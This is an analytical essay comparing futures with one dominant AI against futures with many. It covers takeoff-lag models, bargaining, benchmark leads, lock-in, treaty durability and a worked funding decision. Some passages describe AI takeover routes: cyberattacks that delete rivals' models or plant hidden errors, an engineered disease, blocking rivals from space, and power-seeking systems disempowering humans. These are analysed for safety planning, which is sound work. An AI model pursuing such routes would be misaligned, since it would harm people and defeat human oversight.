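The model leaves out how much stronger the leader is than its rival. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an example in which one AI project has a six-month lead. An AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and then three more to become strongly superintelligent. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months away from the point where progress speeds up. The lag is still six months, but the gap in ability is enormous. This makes no difference in the simple model, because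 a finished defence always works. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if a stronger attacker were more likely to break through, and they leave open which assumption is more realistic.

A more serious limitation is that, in the model, only the second AGI can build its defence, and only after its own takeoff. The second AGI's developers could instead spend years securing their computers beforehand, with help from weaker AI systems. If they finished before the first AGI was ready to attack, even a very long lag between the two takeoffs would not decide the outcome. The model therefore probably overstates the advantage of being first in a world that has prepared for such an attack.

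### Could the AGIs bargain instead?

Fighting is wasteful, so the two AGIs might prefer a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AGIs can't reach one, and defend this assumption by citing Fearon's two causes of war, private information and the inability to commit. The first AGI could accept any concession and still attack, and if its advantage grows over time, every concession makes a later attack more tempting.

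This argument is convincing if the AGIs can't bind themselves, but whether they could is an open question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also admit that the leader might keep a deal if it expected to gain a lot from trade.

Even with perfect commitment, the lag would affect the terms of a deal. Suppose a prize is worth 100, and the leader would lose 2 in an attack that is certain to succeed. The leader expects 98 from attacking, so it would reject any deal that gives the other AGI more than 2. Both would survive, but the leader would decide nearly everything. A deal between AGIs that could each survive an attack would probably be much more equal.

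Two AGIs that bound themselves permanently to one shared goal would become a single agent without a fight. If both stay independent, the model doesn't show what they will agree on. Someone who puts the chance of several survivors at 80 percent still has to divide that 80 percent among the levels.

### The case for several powerful AIs

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) compares a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs have roughly similar power. Millidge leans towards the second, and finds the conditions for an AI to become a singleton quite restrictive.

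The AI would first have to improve itself much faster than its rivals could catch up. If its ability doubles every month and it is a year ahead of a rival on the same path, it is 2¹² = 4,096 times as capable as that rival. If its ability doubles every four months and it is two months ahead, the ratio is only about 1.4. The ratio stays the same while both keep doubling at that rate, and it shrinks if each improvement becomes harder to make than the last.

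Millidge thinks the second case is closer to reality. Today's large models think far more slowly than the AI earlier theorists imagined, which would improve itself within hours because it thought at the speed of a computer chip. In January 2026, training a successor commonly took three to six months, and getting more chips and electricity also takes months or years. He sees signs of diminishing returns in language models' improvement, since developers have to double their resources each time they want to reduce a model's errors by the same amount. But he also gives the counterexample of computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades although, as far as he knows, investment and staff at chip companies did not grow exponentially throughout that time.

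An AI that pulled ahead would have to turn its intelligence into control before its rivals caught up. A cyberattack on rival developers seems the fastest way. It could delete their models or add small errors that take months to find. Millidge thinks an engineered disease might take weeks to months. He expects political influence and market power to take too long in a close race, since elections are years apart.

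A leading AI could also win gradually, if its greater resources let it grow faster than its rivals. Players often win strategy games such as *Civilization* this way. Millidge points out that this happens less in games between humans, because the other players see what is coming and unite against the leader. He thinks European states did something similar in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

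Suppose the leading AI has 30 percent of all power and doubles its power every year, while everyone else's grows by 90 percent. The leader would take between 16 and 17 years to reach half of all power, and until then its rivals are stronger if they all act together. This gives them plenty of time to organise. If the same growth happened every week, they would have less than four months, which is why Millidge makes an exception for extremely fast growth.

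He expects the coalitions to settle into a fairly stable group of powerful AIs, perhaps in two large alliances. In *Civilization*, two such alliances usually fight forever, but real powers can gain from a deal in a way that players trying to win the game cannot. His prediction therefore gives reason to expect several top-level agents, but it doesn't show how well they would coordinate.

Millidge calls his evidence weak and says it would be foolhardy to make such predictions with confidence. An AI might learn new skills continuously, as people do, without waiting for a new model. It could also grow much larger than a human organisation before internal disagreements slowed it down. He adds that a singleton could form later, when AIs begin to settle space. An AI that stopped all others from launching spacecraft could end up with almost everything within reach, even if its rivals survived on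 Earth. But it might have to enforce this ban for thousands or even millions of years, and its rivals could unite against it in that time.

### How large is the lead now?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI ability into a single index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 166 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress at that rate.

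The leading model also changes often. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. This is not quite the same as the lag between developers, because a company can replace its own model at the top.

The lag is longer for some rivals. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. That model, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

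These figures leave out the stronger models that developers often have but haven't released, so the true lead could be longer or belong to someone else. A single score also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but behind in software engineering, which probably matters more for a cyberattack. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised how it calculates the index, so a two-point gap may not mean exactly the same thing under the new method.

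The index measures capability, not power. An AI company with the best model still has to obey its government, and a government with a slightly worse model may have far more computers or soldiers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests that rivals a few months apart in capability can have very different resources.

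In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a lead of seven weeks can be long enough for a singleton to form. If a defence takes 4 days, the second AGI survives only if an attack takes more than 53 days, which is the 49-day lead plus the 4 days of defence. Millidge considers a similar gap but expects several survivors, because he doubts that an AI could improve itself enough and take control within a few weeks. The main disagreement is therefore about how long a decisive attack would take, which no test of today's models measures directly.

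A close race between AI companies is weak evidence against a singleton. Millidge observes that fewer people expect a singleton now that many companies are close together than when OpenAI was clearly years ahead. But companies would also race like this if they believed the first AGI would take everything. The close race makes a singleton somewhat less likely by shortening the winner's lead, but even a small lead might be enough.

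### How long a singleton could last

A level that is likely to arise may matter little if it soon disappears. Bostrom says a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if security technology let it prevent every internal challenge. An order could be stable in this sense and still change its aims. For example, a world republic could last for a million years while its voters changed its policies every decade.

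*Lock-in* is often a stronger claim than that a level of coordination will last. *What is lock-in?* gives a definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originates from Earth. The world republic doesn't meet Riedel's definition unless the locked-in value is democracy itself.

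In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make this kind of permanence technically possible. Besides correcting errors in a stored goal, the founders could store whole minds that understand it and restart them from the original copy to apply the goal to new situations. This would partly solve the problem that an old instruction may have no clear meaning in a changed world. An institution staffed by AGIs that share the goal would not lose officials to death, and it could check its staff against earlier copies. If it also had backups in many places and no rival strong enough to defeat it, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

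Even without a conquest, a large majority of the world's powers could agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Enforced agreements could therefore turn into a permanent order, even if some of the founders later regretted it.

The argument is about what is possible, and it assumes that people can build an AGI that reliably keeps the goals they give it, which nobody knows how to do yet. Stored minds might also disagree about a new situation, and somebody would have to choose which of them to consult. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could be unusually important, and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

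We can't settle from history whether a singleton would last. The Qin state conquered its last rival in 221 BCE and united China after centuries of war. Its first emperor expected his dynasty to last for ten thousand generations, but it lasted about fifteen years. The Catholic Church has lasted nearly 2,000 years, though its doctrines have changed a good deal in that time. These examples are a good reason to doubt that a singleton that depends on people would be permanent. They are much weaker evidence about a singleton that doesn't depend on people, because keeping the same values for a million years would be unprecedented, but so would being able to restore every official from a backup.

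### How long treaties and balances last

Agreements without an enforcer usually last for decades. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of five powers from 1922 until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles almost 32. These three treaties lasted about 26 years on average. If such treaties failed at a steady 4 percent a year, fewer than 2 percent would last a century.

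Three famous failures aren't a fair sample, because they leave out treaties that are still working. The Antarctic Treaty has kept military bases off a continent since 1961, though its members have probably been less tempted to break it, since no power has needed Antarctica to survive. A treaty on AI could be more like the naval treaty, because a change in technology can quickly make the agreed limits useless to one side. The AI arrangements of late 2026 are too recent to add to this record.

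Balances of power can last longer than the treaties within them. After 1815, Europe had no war that involved all its great powers until 1914, although several of them fought in the Crimea. Coalitions stopped Napoleon and Hitler from dominating the continent. Gordeeva thinks a balance between blocs could be reasonably stable today if the blocs are about equally strong, stable internally and content with what they have. These conditions are hard to meet. A balance may also preserve the system without protecting every state in it. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves in the late eighteenth century partly by dividing up Poland, which then ceased to exist as an independent state for more than a century.

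Planners who treat their best guess of a yearly risk as certain can be far too pessimistic about the distant future. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of an event next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without one, or about 1.2 percent (1/83) in this case. If that were the true yearly risk forever, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another 1,000 years would be about 1 in 180,000. But the true risk may be much lower, and each year without nuclear war makes this more likely. If the estimate is updated after each such year, the chance of another 1,000 is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1,001), or about 8 percent.

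Agreements that a strong body enforces should last longer, as long as that body can still punish the strongest member. Two historical cases, though neither involved the whole world, suggest that a world could move up the scale by agreement as well as by conquest, and down it without a major war. The thirteen American states began as a loose confederation whose congress couldn't collect taxes, and in 1789 they replaced it with a federal government that could. The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen independent states in 1991.

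Unaligned competitors might last for a very long time if none can defeat the others. Selection may slowly change what they want, but they would still have no agreement. Millidge suspects that a region of space becomes almost impossible to take from an AI that has held it for a few million years. If many AIs each hold such regions, the number of powers could be locked in even though no singleton exists.

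### A rare step that nobody can reverse

The transition table below combines these possibilities. It uses three levels, counting both kinds of agreement as one, and shows the chance that a world starting at each level will be at the same level or another a century later. All the numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that a singleton never ends.

| Level now | Competitors | Agreements | Locked-in singleton |
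|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned competitors | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Agreements | 20% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Locked-in singleton | 0% | 0% | 100% |

From competition, the world is fifteen times as likely to move to agreements in a given century as to a singleton. Applying the table again and again to a world that starts with unaligned competitors gives these chances:

| Time from now | Competitors | Agreements | Locked-in singleton |
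|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| 10,000 years | 13% | 20% | 67% |
| 50,000 years | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

In the long run the world becomes a singleton, because it can leave the other two levels but can never leave this one. Better agreements delay this outcome but don't prevent it. A world that always had agreements would take about 13,800 years to reach a 50 percent chance of a singleton, compared with about 3,400 years for a world of permanent competition.

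The result depends heavily on the zeros in the last row. If a singleton had a 1 percent chance per century of collapsing into competition, the world would spend about 53 percent of its time under a singleton in the long run. With a 10 percent chance, it would spend about 10 percent. The case for lock-in therefore matters more to a long-term forecast than the exact chance that a singleton forms in any one century.

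The chance of forming a singleton also has to stay above some minimum. Suppose it is 2 percent this century and halves each century after that, perhaps because defences improve or the powers move further apart. The total chance that a singleton ever forms is then only about 4 percent.

Several steps may be irreversible, such as extinction or a permanent division of space among well-defended powers. The first one to occur determines where the world ends up. If extinction is always three times as likely as a permanent singleton, and no other irreversible step is possible, three quarters of such worlds eventually die out and the rest become singletons. Doubling both probabilities would make these outcomes arrive sooner without changing their shares.

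## Comparing how good or bad each level would be

A world's level doesn't show how good life in it is. In 1884, fourteen governments, nearly all of them European, met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa. The rules may have helped them avoid fighting one another, which counts as coordination under this classification. No African delegation took part, and within thirty years the European powers had taken almost the whole continent. Without the agreement, Africans might have kept more of their land, or they might have been conquered anyway and also suffered through wars between the conquerors.

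A singleton, at the top of the scale, can also be good or bad. A high level of coordination makes a government or a group of powers better at achieving its goals, and whether that is good for anyone else depends on what those goals are.

### What a singleton could gain and lose

Bostrom lists four disasters that a good singleton could prevent: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution towards a future nobody would choose. On inequality, he argues that if people set up a singleton before anyone gains a decisive technological lead, it can share the benefits more equally than the eventual winner would. A state that gains such a lead and takes most of the world's resources may itself become a singleton, so having a singleton does not by itself prevent inequality.

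An example with invented numbers shows why the timing of an agreement matters. Ten states each have a 10 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, and each values its winnings at their square root, so extra wealth matters less to a richer state. The contest is worth 0.1 × √100 = 1 to each state, while an equal share of 10 is worth about 3.2, so all ten would agree to share. If one state's chance later rises to 60 percent, the contest is worth 6 to that state, so it will demand at least 36 of the 100, and once it has won, it has no reason to share.

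The main disadvantage of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there are no neighbours to limit the damage. A bad state's neighbours can invade, as Vietnam did when it drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. They can take in people who leave, as West Germany took in roughly three million East Germans before the Berlin Wall went up. They can also overtake the bad state economically, develop technology that eventually reaches it, or give its reformers an example to follow.

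A world government that is less likely to go bad than an ordinary state may still be bad more of the time, because nobody outside can end its bad periods. Suppose an ordinary state stays good for 100 years on average, then bad for 50 until something corrects it. It is bad a third of the time. If a world government stays good for 1,000 years on average but its bad periods last 5,000, it is bad 83 percent of the time.

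Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by containing many different societies. People could then leave a bad society or copy a better one. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies a limit to this solution. Protecting the right to leave requires an authority that can overrule any society that traps its members, and nobody could escape that authority if it were itself bad.

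A singleton could also add layers of bureaucracy, though Bostrom thinks this burden would vary a lot between types of singleton. Creating one by force could cause a terrible war, and in some situations trying to prevent one could too.

### One superintelligence or ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who built the Lag-Attack-Defence model, tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They suppose that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of being *aligned* with humanity, meaning that its values match ours. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is only a 10 percent chance that it is aligned, but if many AGIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

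If each of ten independent systems has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With thirty systems, it is about 96 percent.

But the systems may not be independent. Developers use similar training methods and data and copy one another's successes, so a flaw in one system could easily be in all of them. If all ten succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10 percent. If they are equally likely to be independent or to succeed or fail together, that chance is about 38 percent.

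On average, one in ten systems is aligned with or without correlation, but correlation changes how likely the aligned systems are to come in groups. This can help or hurt people.

| Aligned systems needed to protect people | Chance with ten independent systems | Chance if all ten share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

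A single superintelligence also has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, so on these numbers ten independent systems are safer only if one or two aligned systems can protect everybody.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that a minority of aligned systems would be enough, because they could join coalitions. An aligned system could offer the others something they want in return for leaving the Earth alone, but this would be harder if the others could take it by force. Humans are also much easier to kill than computers, so an aligned system might survive a war that killed everyone it was trying to protect. If one system is aligned and each of the other nine has an independent 10 percent chance of eventually doing something that kills all humans, the probability that people survive is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent.

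Having more systems therefore makes it more likely that humanity has an ally, but also that someone attacks humanity. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, raises this worry even about superintelligences that humans control. It suggests that people could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of them, but only if the number stays small.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that lasting conflict could make a single superintelligence the safer option. If a single system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten systems is aligned, then ten systems are better than one if people have more than about a 15 percent chance of doing well when at least one is aligned (0.65 × 0.15 ≈ 0.10).

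This comparison also assumes that a system is equally likely to be aligned in both worlds. Ten developers in a race may take less care. If the race cuts each system's chance of being aligned to 2 percent, the chance of at least one aligned system is about 18 percent, and a single careful project with a 20 percent chance would do better. But Millidge points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that people who build a single dominant AI have to align it on the first attempt. If several systems keep one another in check, people may have time to learn from a failure.

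### Duettmann's case for many centres of power

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds technology research, says she thinks people have given too little attention to futures with many powerful AI systems. She accepts that such futures have serious risks. Dangerous technology could spread to many people, someone might always be trying to take over, and everyone might get stuck in a situation that nobody likes. She also mentions the argument that the United States should act while it is ahead, because it may soon lose its chance to spread Enlightenment values worldwide.

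Duettmann lists more dangers for a unipolar future. A single organisation might lock in bad values, provoke rivals to strike first, or stagnate. Her example of stagnation is the boards that approve research on human subjects, whose role has gradually expanded in ways that hold back progress. Competition for the top position would favour ruthless people. A central store of technology would attract attackers, and one accident there could be catastrophic. The organisation would probably also have fewer people looking for faults in its AI systems than a whole industry would, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily. She also argues that concentrated power has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide.

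A longer list of dangers doesn't prove that a future is worse, because one danger can outweigh several others. First strikes would mostly occur while a singleton was forming, so the risk of them is a reason not to try to build one but has little bearing on life under an established one. The historical evidence comes from national governments, all of which had foreign rivals. Duettmann concludes only that a multipolar future may be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

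The future she hopes for has much more coordination than its critics usually imagine. She describes people, institutions and AI systems cooperating through shared rules and norms, which would put her world at the level of informal restraint or enforced agreements. Both sides could be right, because critics of multipolar AI often have unaligned competitors in mind.

Some of her proposals would make correlated failures or conflict less likely. One is to build larger systems like seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each component only the access it needs. An attacker who takes over one component then can't easily reach the rest, which helps stop a failure from spreading, but this wouldn't help if every developer had made the same mistake in training. She also wants personal AI agents that find trading partners, negotiate and check that others keep their promises, so that people can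 make agreements they would now find too expensive or risky.

### Losing power to many agents at once

Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that several powerful AI systems could leave humans with no power even if no system ruled the others. He compares humans in such a world to chimpanzees today, which have almost no say in what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the Earth.

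The comparison also suggests that having some allies among the powerful may not be enough to protect a weaker group. Many people care about chimpanzees and have set up sanctuaries and laws to protect them, but wild chimpanzees have still become much rarer over the past century because other people wanted their forests. Unlike chimpanzees, though, humans can influence what the new agents are like before those agents become powerful.

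Carlsmith thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable AI systems sought power in ways people didn't intend and also drove most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition depends on how many systems there are, so someone could correctly predict whether one AGI or several will survive without knowing whether people will keep any control.

Agreements between the systems could make the human position worse. The coordination level depends only on arrangements that the top-level agents prefer, so a treaty that benefits two powers by 5 each and harms everyone else by a total of 20 raises the coordination level but leaves the world worse off by 10. The petrol stations whose algorithms kept prices high similarly gained at drivers' expense.

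Rivalry can give weaker parties a choice of partners. In 1956, the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later financed much of it. If the superpowers had agreed not to interfere with each other, Egypt might have found no one else to fund the dam. But Soviet–American rivalry also made wars in Vietnam and Angola longer and more destructive. Outsiders tend to benefit from competing offers and suffer from military competition, so they would probably do best under an agreement that banned force but left the powers free to outbid each other.

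*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that bargaining can produce an efficient but unfair result. Even a world where one power owns everything can be efficient, because the others could gain only at that power's expense. Powers with a head start may also use it to make their advantage permanent, and then rapid growth for everyone wouldn't help the weaker ones catch up.

### Whether compromise can secure most of what is valuable

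Who rules might not matter if all rulers eventually came to want the same good things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then bringing such a future about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange to most people that a ruler would ignore them. If there are none, different people have little reason to reach exactly the same view. People today agree on a lot, such as the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will disagree more about what to do with them, and views that are close now may end up very far apart.

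The disagreement matters because Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They call such a future "mostly-great" and think compromise between people with different values is the most likely way to reach one.

In one example, most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, and the Milky Way has more than enough room for it. A smaller group wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where it is. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets nearly everything it wants. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society whose members have both.

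Compromise works much less well between groups whose values are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. Two such groups both want every galaxy, so one's gain is the other's loss unless they find a use that satisfies both. Similar values may even make trade harder. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

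The right values must also have some power behind them. Suppose 1 percent of people hold the right view and rulers are chosen at random. A single ruler has a 1 percent chance of holding it. A group of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including someone who does, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes someone. This is a reason to prefer many agents, but only if those who hold the right view can trade with the rest. A world government that decides everything by majority vote could ban what a minority values most, even where the majority would have accepted a trade.

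Trade could help some of those who can't bargain for themselves. People have ended many injustices through protests and strikes, but the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't use either. Designers could also create digital minds that never complain about their treatment. If improving such lives were cheap, a minority who cared about them could pay everyone else to do it. These trades require agreements that hold, so they are more likely to work under enforced agreements or one enforced order than among unaligned competitors.

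### Threats and the weight of suffering

The same bargaining can go badly wrong if one side threatens to do something the other finds terrible. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover pays. Even if nobody carries out such a threat, people with good values may lose much of what they own to those more willing to make threats.

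Carried-out threats especially concern people with *suffering-focused* views, who think preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness. If 99 percent of all resources produce good things, 1 percent go to carrying out threats, and each unit of suffering counts 100 times as much as a unit of good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty world.

The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusions about a world where people trade and also spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats. These conclusions depend on whether value has an upper limit and on how one weighs bad things against good ones.

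| What the right moral view says | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and bad things don't count much more than good ones | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and bad things count much more | Unlikely |
| Value has an upper limit, and good and bad things count separately, so extra good can't make up for the bad | Unlikely |
| Value has no upper limit, and bad things don't count much more | Uncertain |
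| Value has no upper limit, and bad things count much more | Unlikely |

If people can prevent such threats, only the views without an upper limit remain a problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. They aren't sure that powers with different values would all accept a legal system that did this, or that it would last. They say that they haven't studied threats closely and that little public work on them exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them.

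Someone who wants to prevent suffering has to weigh the threats between rival powers against the chance of a cruel singleton. Suppose rival powers always spent 1 percent of resources on causing suffering and a cruel singleton spent 50 percent. Rivalry and a singleton would then be equally bad on average if the singleton had a 2 percent chance of being cruel. If that chance were higher, rivalry would cause less suffering on average.

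### What the ranking depends on

No order of the five levels is right for every planner, because people who agree about the facts may still weigh extreme outcomes differently. Suppose ten AI systems each control a tenth of all resources, and each has a 10 percent chance of using its share well. On average, a tenth of all resources would be used well, the same as if one system with the same 10 percent chance controlled everything.

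For someone with linear values, ten systems are therefore as good as one, and any conflict between them makes them worse than one. For someone who values a good share by its square root, on a scale where 1 is the best possible future, ten independent systems are worth 0.25 on average and one system is worth 0.10. Ten systems remain better unless conflict destroys more than about 60 percent of the value. If all ten turn out the same way, they are worth 0.10 on average, and conflict can only lower that.

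The ranking also depends on whose values would prevail. If people knew how to choose a ruler or build a system with a 25 percent chance of using everything well, that ruler or system would be as good as the ten independent systems, even for the person who values shares by their square root. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that people who believe moral truth is discoverable tend to be more comfortable with a single agent that reflects on what is right. People who fear extreme misuse of technology also tolerate more concentrated power, while those who fear permanent mistakes would rather spread power out and accept some disorder.

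A planner who is unsure about all of this probably has most reason to favour enforced agreements between independent powers. Such agreements can prevent the most destructive conflicts while leaving other powers in place to correct a power that goes bad, although outsiders need their own protection. One enforced order becomes more attractive if a single cheat could destroy everyone, because enforcement under an agreement might come too late. Informal restraint also keeps the powers independent but gives less protection when the stakes are highest. Unaligned competitors are hard to justify except as an alternative to a ruler with terrible goals. A single agent could be the best or the worst of the five, so a planner would need unusually good evidence about its goals before choosing it.

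## Using the levels to choose what to do now

A planner who hopes for enforced agreements still has to prepare for the other levels, because nobody knows which one will come about. The table lists the main conflicts that remain at each level and some work that people could start now to prevent them or limit the damage.

| Level | Main conflicts that remain | Work that could start now |
|---|---|---|
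| Single agent | Fights over who forms it, repression of anyone left without influence, clashes with outside civilisations | Limits on what a future controller can do |
| Many agents under one enforced order | Factions, disputes over succession, repression, provinces that break away | Rules for succession, and armed forces that no single office commands |
| Independent powers with enforced agreements | Disputes that no agreement covers, incompatible demands, war when one power outgrows the enforcer | Inspection methods and automatic penalties |
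| Independent powers with informal restraint | Secret breaches, surprise attacks, preventive wars | Earlier detection of breaches, regular contact between rivals |
| Unaligned competitors | Races for unclaimed resources, raids, threats, shifting alliances, every cause of war between powers | Stronger defences, and less harmful ways for failed negotiations to end |

Some of this work helps at more than one level. For example, a method for finding secret weapons factories supports both formal treaties and informal restraint. But few planners can pay for everything in the last column, so they need a way to choose.

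### A worked decision

Suppose a foundation has enough money for one large programme. To keep the decision simple, it sorts the levels into three groups. It combines the top two levels into one group, called "single agent". It counts informal restraint under "competitors", because nobody enforces promises at either of the bottom two levels.

The foundation is considering three programmes. The first designs constraints on a future controller, such as courts with their own forces. The second develops ways to verify agreements. The third develops safeguards for bargaining, such as a lottery that rivals agree to use instead of war if talks fail. The payoffs below show how much each programme would improve a world at a given level, compared with doing nothing. All the numbers are invented.

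| Programme | Single agent (0.3) | Enforced agreements (0.3) | Competitors (0.4) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on a controller | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Ways to verify agreements | 1 | 8 | 3 | 3.9 | 9 |
| Safeguards for bargaining | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3.7 | 10 |

The expected value is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its level. Verification has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.9, the highest of the three.

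*Regret* is how much more the foundation would have achieved with the best programme for the level that came about. If it pays for verification and a single agent takes over, it gets 1 instead of a possible 10, so its regret is 9. Constraints have the smallest worst-case regret, 7, which occurs if the world ends up with competitors. A foundation that mainly wants to avoid a terrible mistake would therefore choose constraints.

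The regret rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody trusts them. But it gives a very unlikely level as much influence as a likely one, and adding an option it would reject can change its choice. Suppose we add a fourth programme that is worth 9.5 under competition and nothing otherwise. Neither rule would choose it, since its expected value is 3.8 and its largest regret is 10. But adding it raises the largest regret of constraints to 9.5, so the regret rule now favours verification.

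Expected value has the opposite weakness, because small changes in the probabilities can change the choice. If the foundation moves 0.1 of probability from enforced agreements to single agent, constraints rise to 4.4, while safeguards fall to 3.4 and verification to 3.2. Constraints are then best by both rules. Moving only 0.02 makes constraints and verification equal. Nobody can estimate the chance of a future world order to within two percentage points, so the foundation should treat the original three values as a tie.

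One response is to split the money. If half the money achieves half the benefit, spending half on constraints and a quarter on each of the others has an expected value of 3.7 and a largest regret of 4.75. This greatly reduces the largest regret and only slightly lowers the expected value. Splitting the money doesn't work if a programme needs a minimum size, as a network of monitoring satellites would.

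The foundation could also look for better information. If it knew the level beforehand, it could always choose the best programme and would get 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2 on average. Verification, the best programme without that knowledge, averages 3.9, so knowing the level would add 4.3 and more than double the expected value. Knowing only whether a single agent will take over would add 2.8.

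The foundation could also wait until the level becomes clear. If every programme still had at least 48 percent of its benefit by then, waiting would be better than paying for verification now (0.48 × 8.2 ≈ 3.9). But constraints on a controller are probably worthless once the controller is in power. If constraints lose all their benefit and the other two programmes lose half, waiting is worth only 2.75.

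### When the choice changes the odds

So far, the foundation's choice has not affected which level comes about. A verification programme could well affect it, because governments may refuse to sign a treaty until they can check that others are complying.

Suppose the programme moves 0.1 of probability from competitors to enforced agreements. Its expected payoff rises from 3.9 to 4.4, but this leaves out the main benefit: the world is more likely to reach a better level. To include that benefit, the foundation has to say how good each level would be if the foundation did nothing. Suppose the average values are 20 for a single agent, 60 for enforced agreements and 30 for competitors.

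Regret needs a different fix because it compares programmes within the same world, and now the programme partly determines which world comes about. The foundation can solve this by adding a case in which enforced agreements happen only if it pays for verification.

| Programme | Single agent in any case (0.3) | Agreements in any case (0.3) | Competitors in any case (0.3) | Agreements only with verification (0.1) | Expected value | Largest regret |
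|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on a controller | 30 | 62 | 30 | 30 | 39.6 | 38 |
| Ways to verify agreements | 21 | 68 | 33 | 68 | 43.4 | 9 |
| Safeguards for bargaining | 20 | 63 | 37 | 37 | 39.7 | 31 |

Verification is now clearly best by both rules. With these values, each percentage point of probability it moves from competitors to agreements adds 0.35, more than its original lead of 0.2 over safeguards. The foundation should therefore spend much of its time estimating how far each programme would shift the probabilities, which the first table left out.

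A programme can also shift the probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose people become more willing to accept a single controller once they believe the constraints will work, and this moves 0.05 of probability from enforced agreements to single agent. The expected payoff of constraints rises from 3.6 to 4.0, because the world they were designed for is now more likely, but the total value falls from 39.6 to 38.0. A planner who counted only the payoffs would therefore rate the programme more highly even though it made the dangerous outcome more likely.

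### Checking that the parts of a scenario fit together

To estimate payoffs like these, a planner has to imagine each world in some detail, and the details may contradict each other. For example, a world with an enforced treaty makes little sense if nobody can check compliance.

Choosing developments at random can produce contradictory futures. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, listed developments that might come before artificial general intelligence and added a button that generates a future from them. The user gives each development a probability, and the button selects each one independently. If a user gives rapid progress and stagnation in computer chips a 40 percent chance each, both will appear in 16 percent of the futures. Kokotajlo suggests discarding silly results, or generating five years at a time and revising the probabilities after each step.

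Most teams remove contradictions by judgment. CFG, a European policy organisation, built its scenarios for advanced AI from nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 combinations of answers. It removed combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

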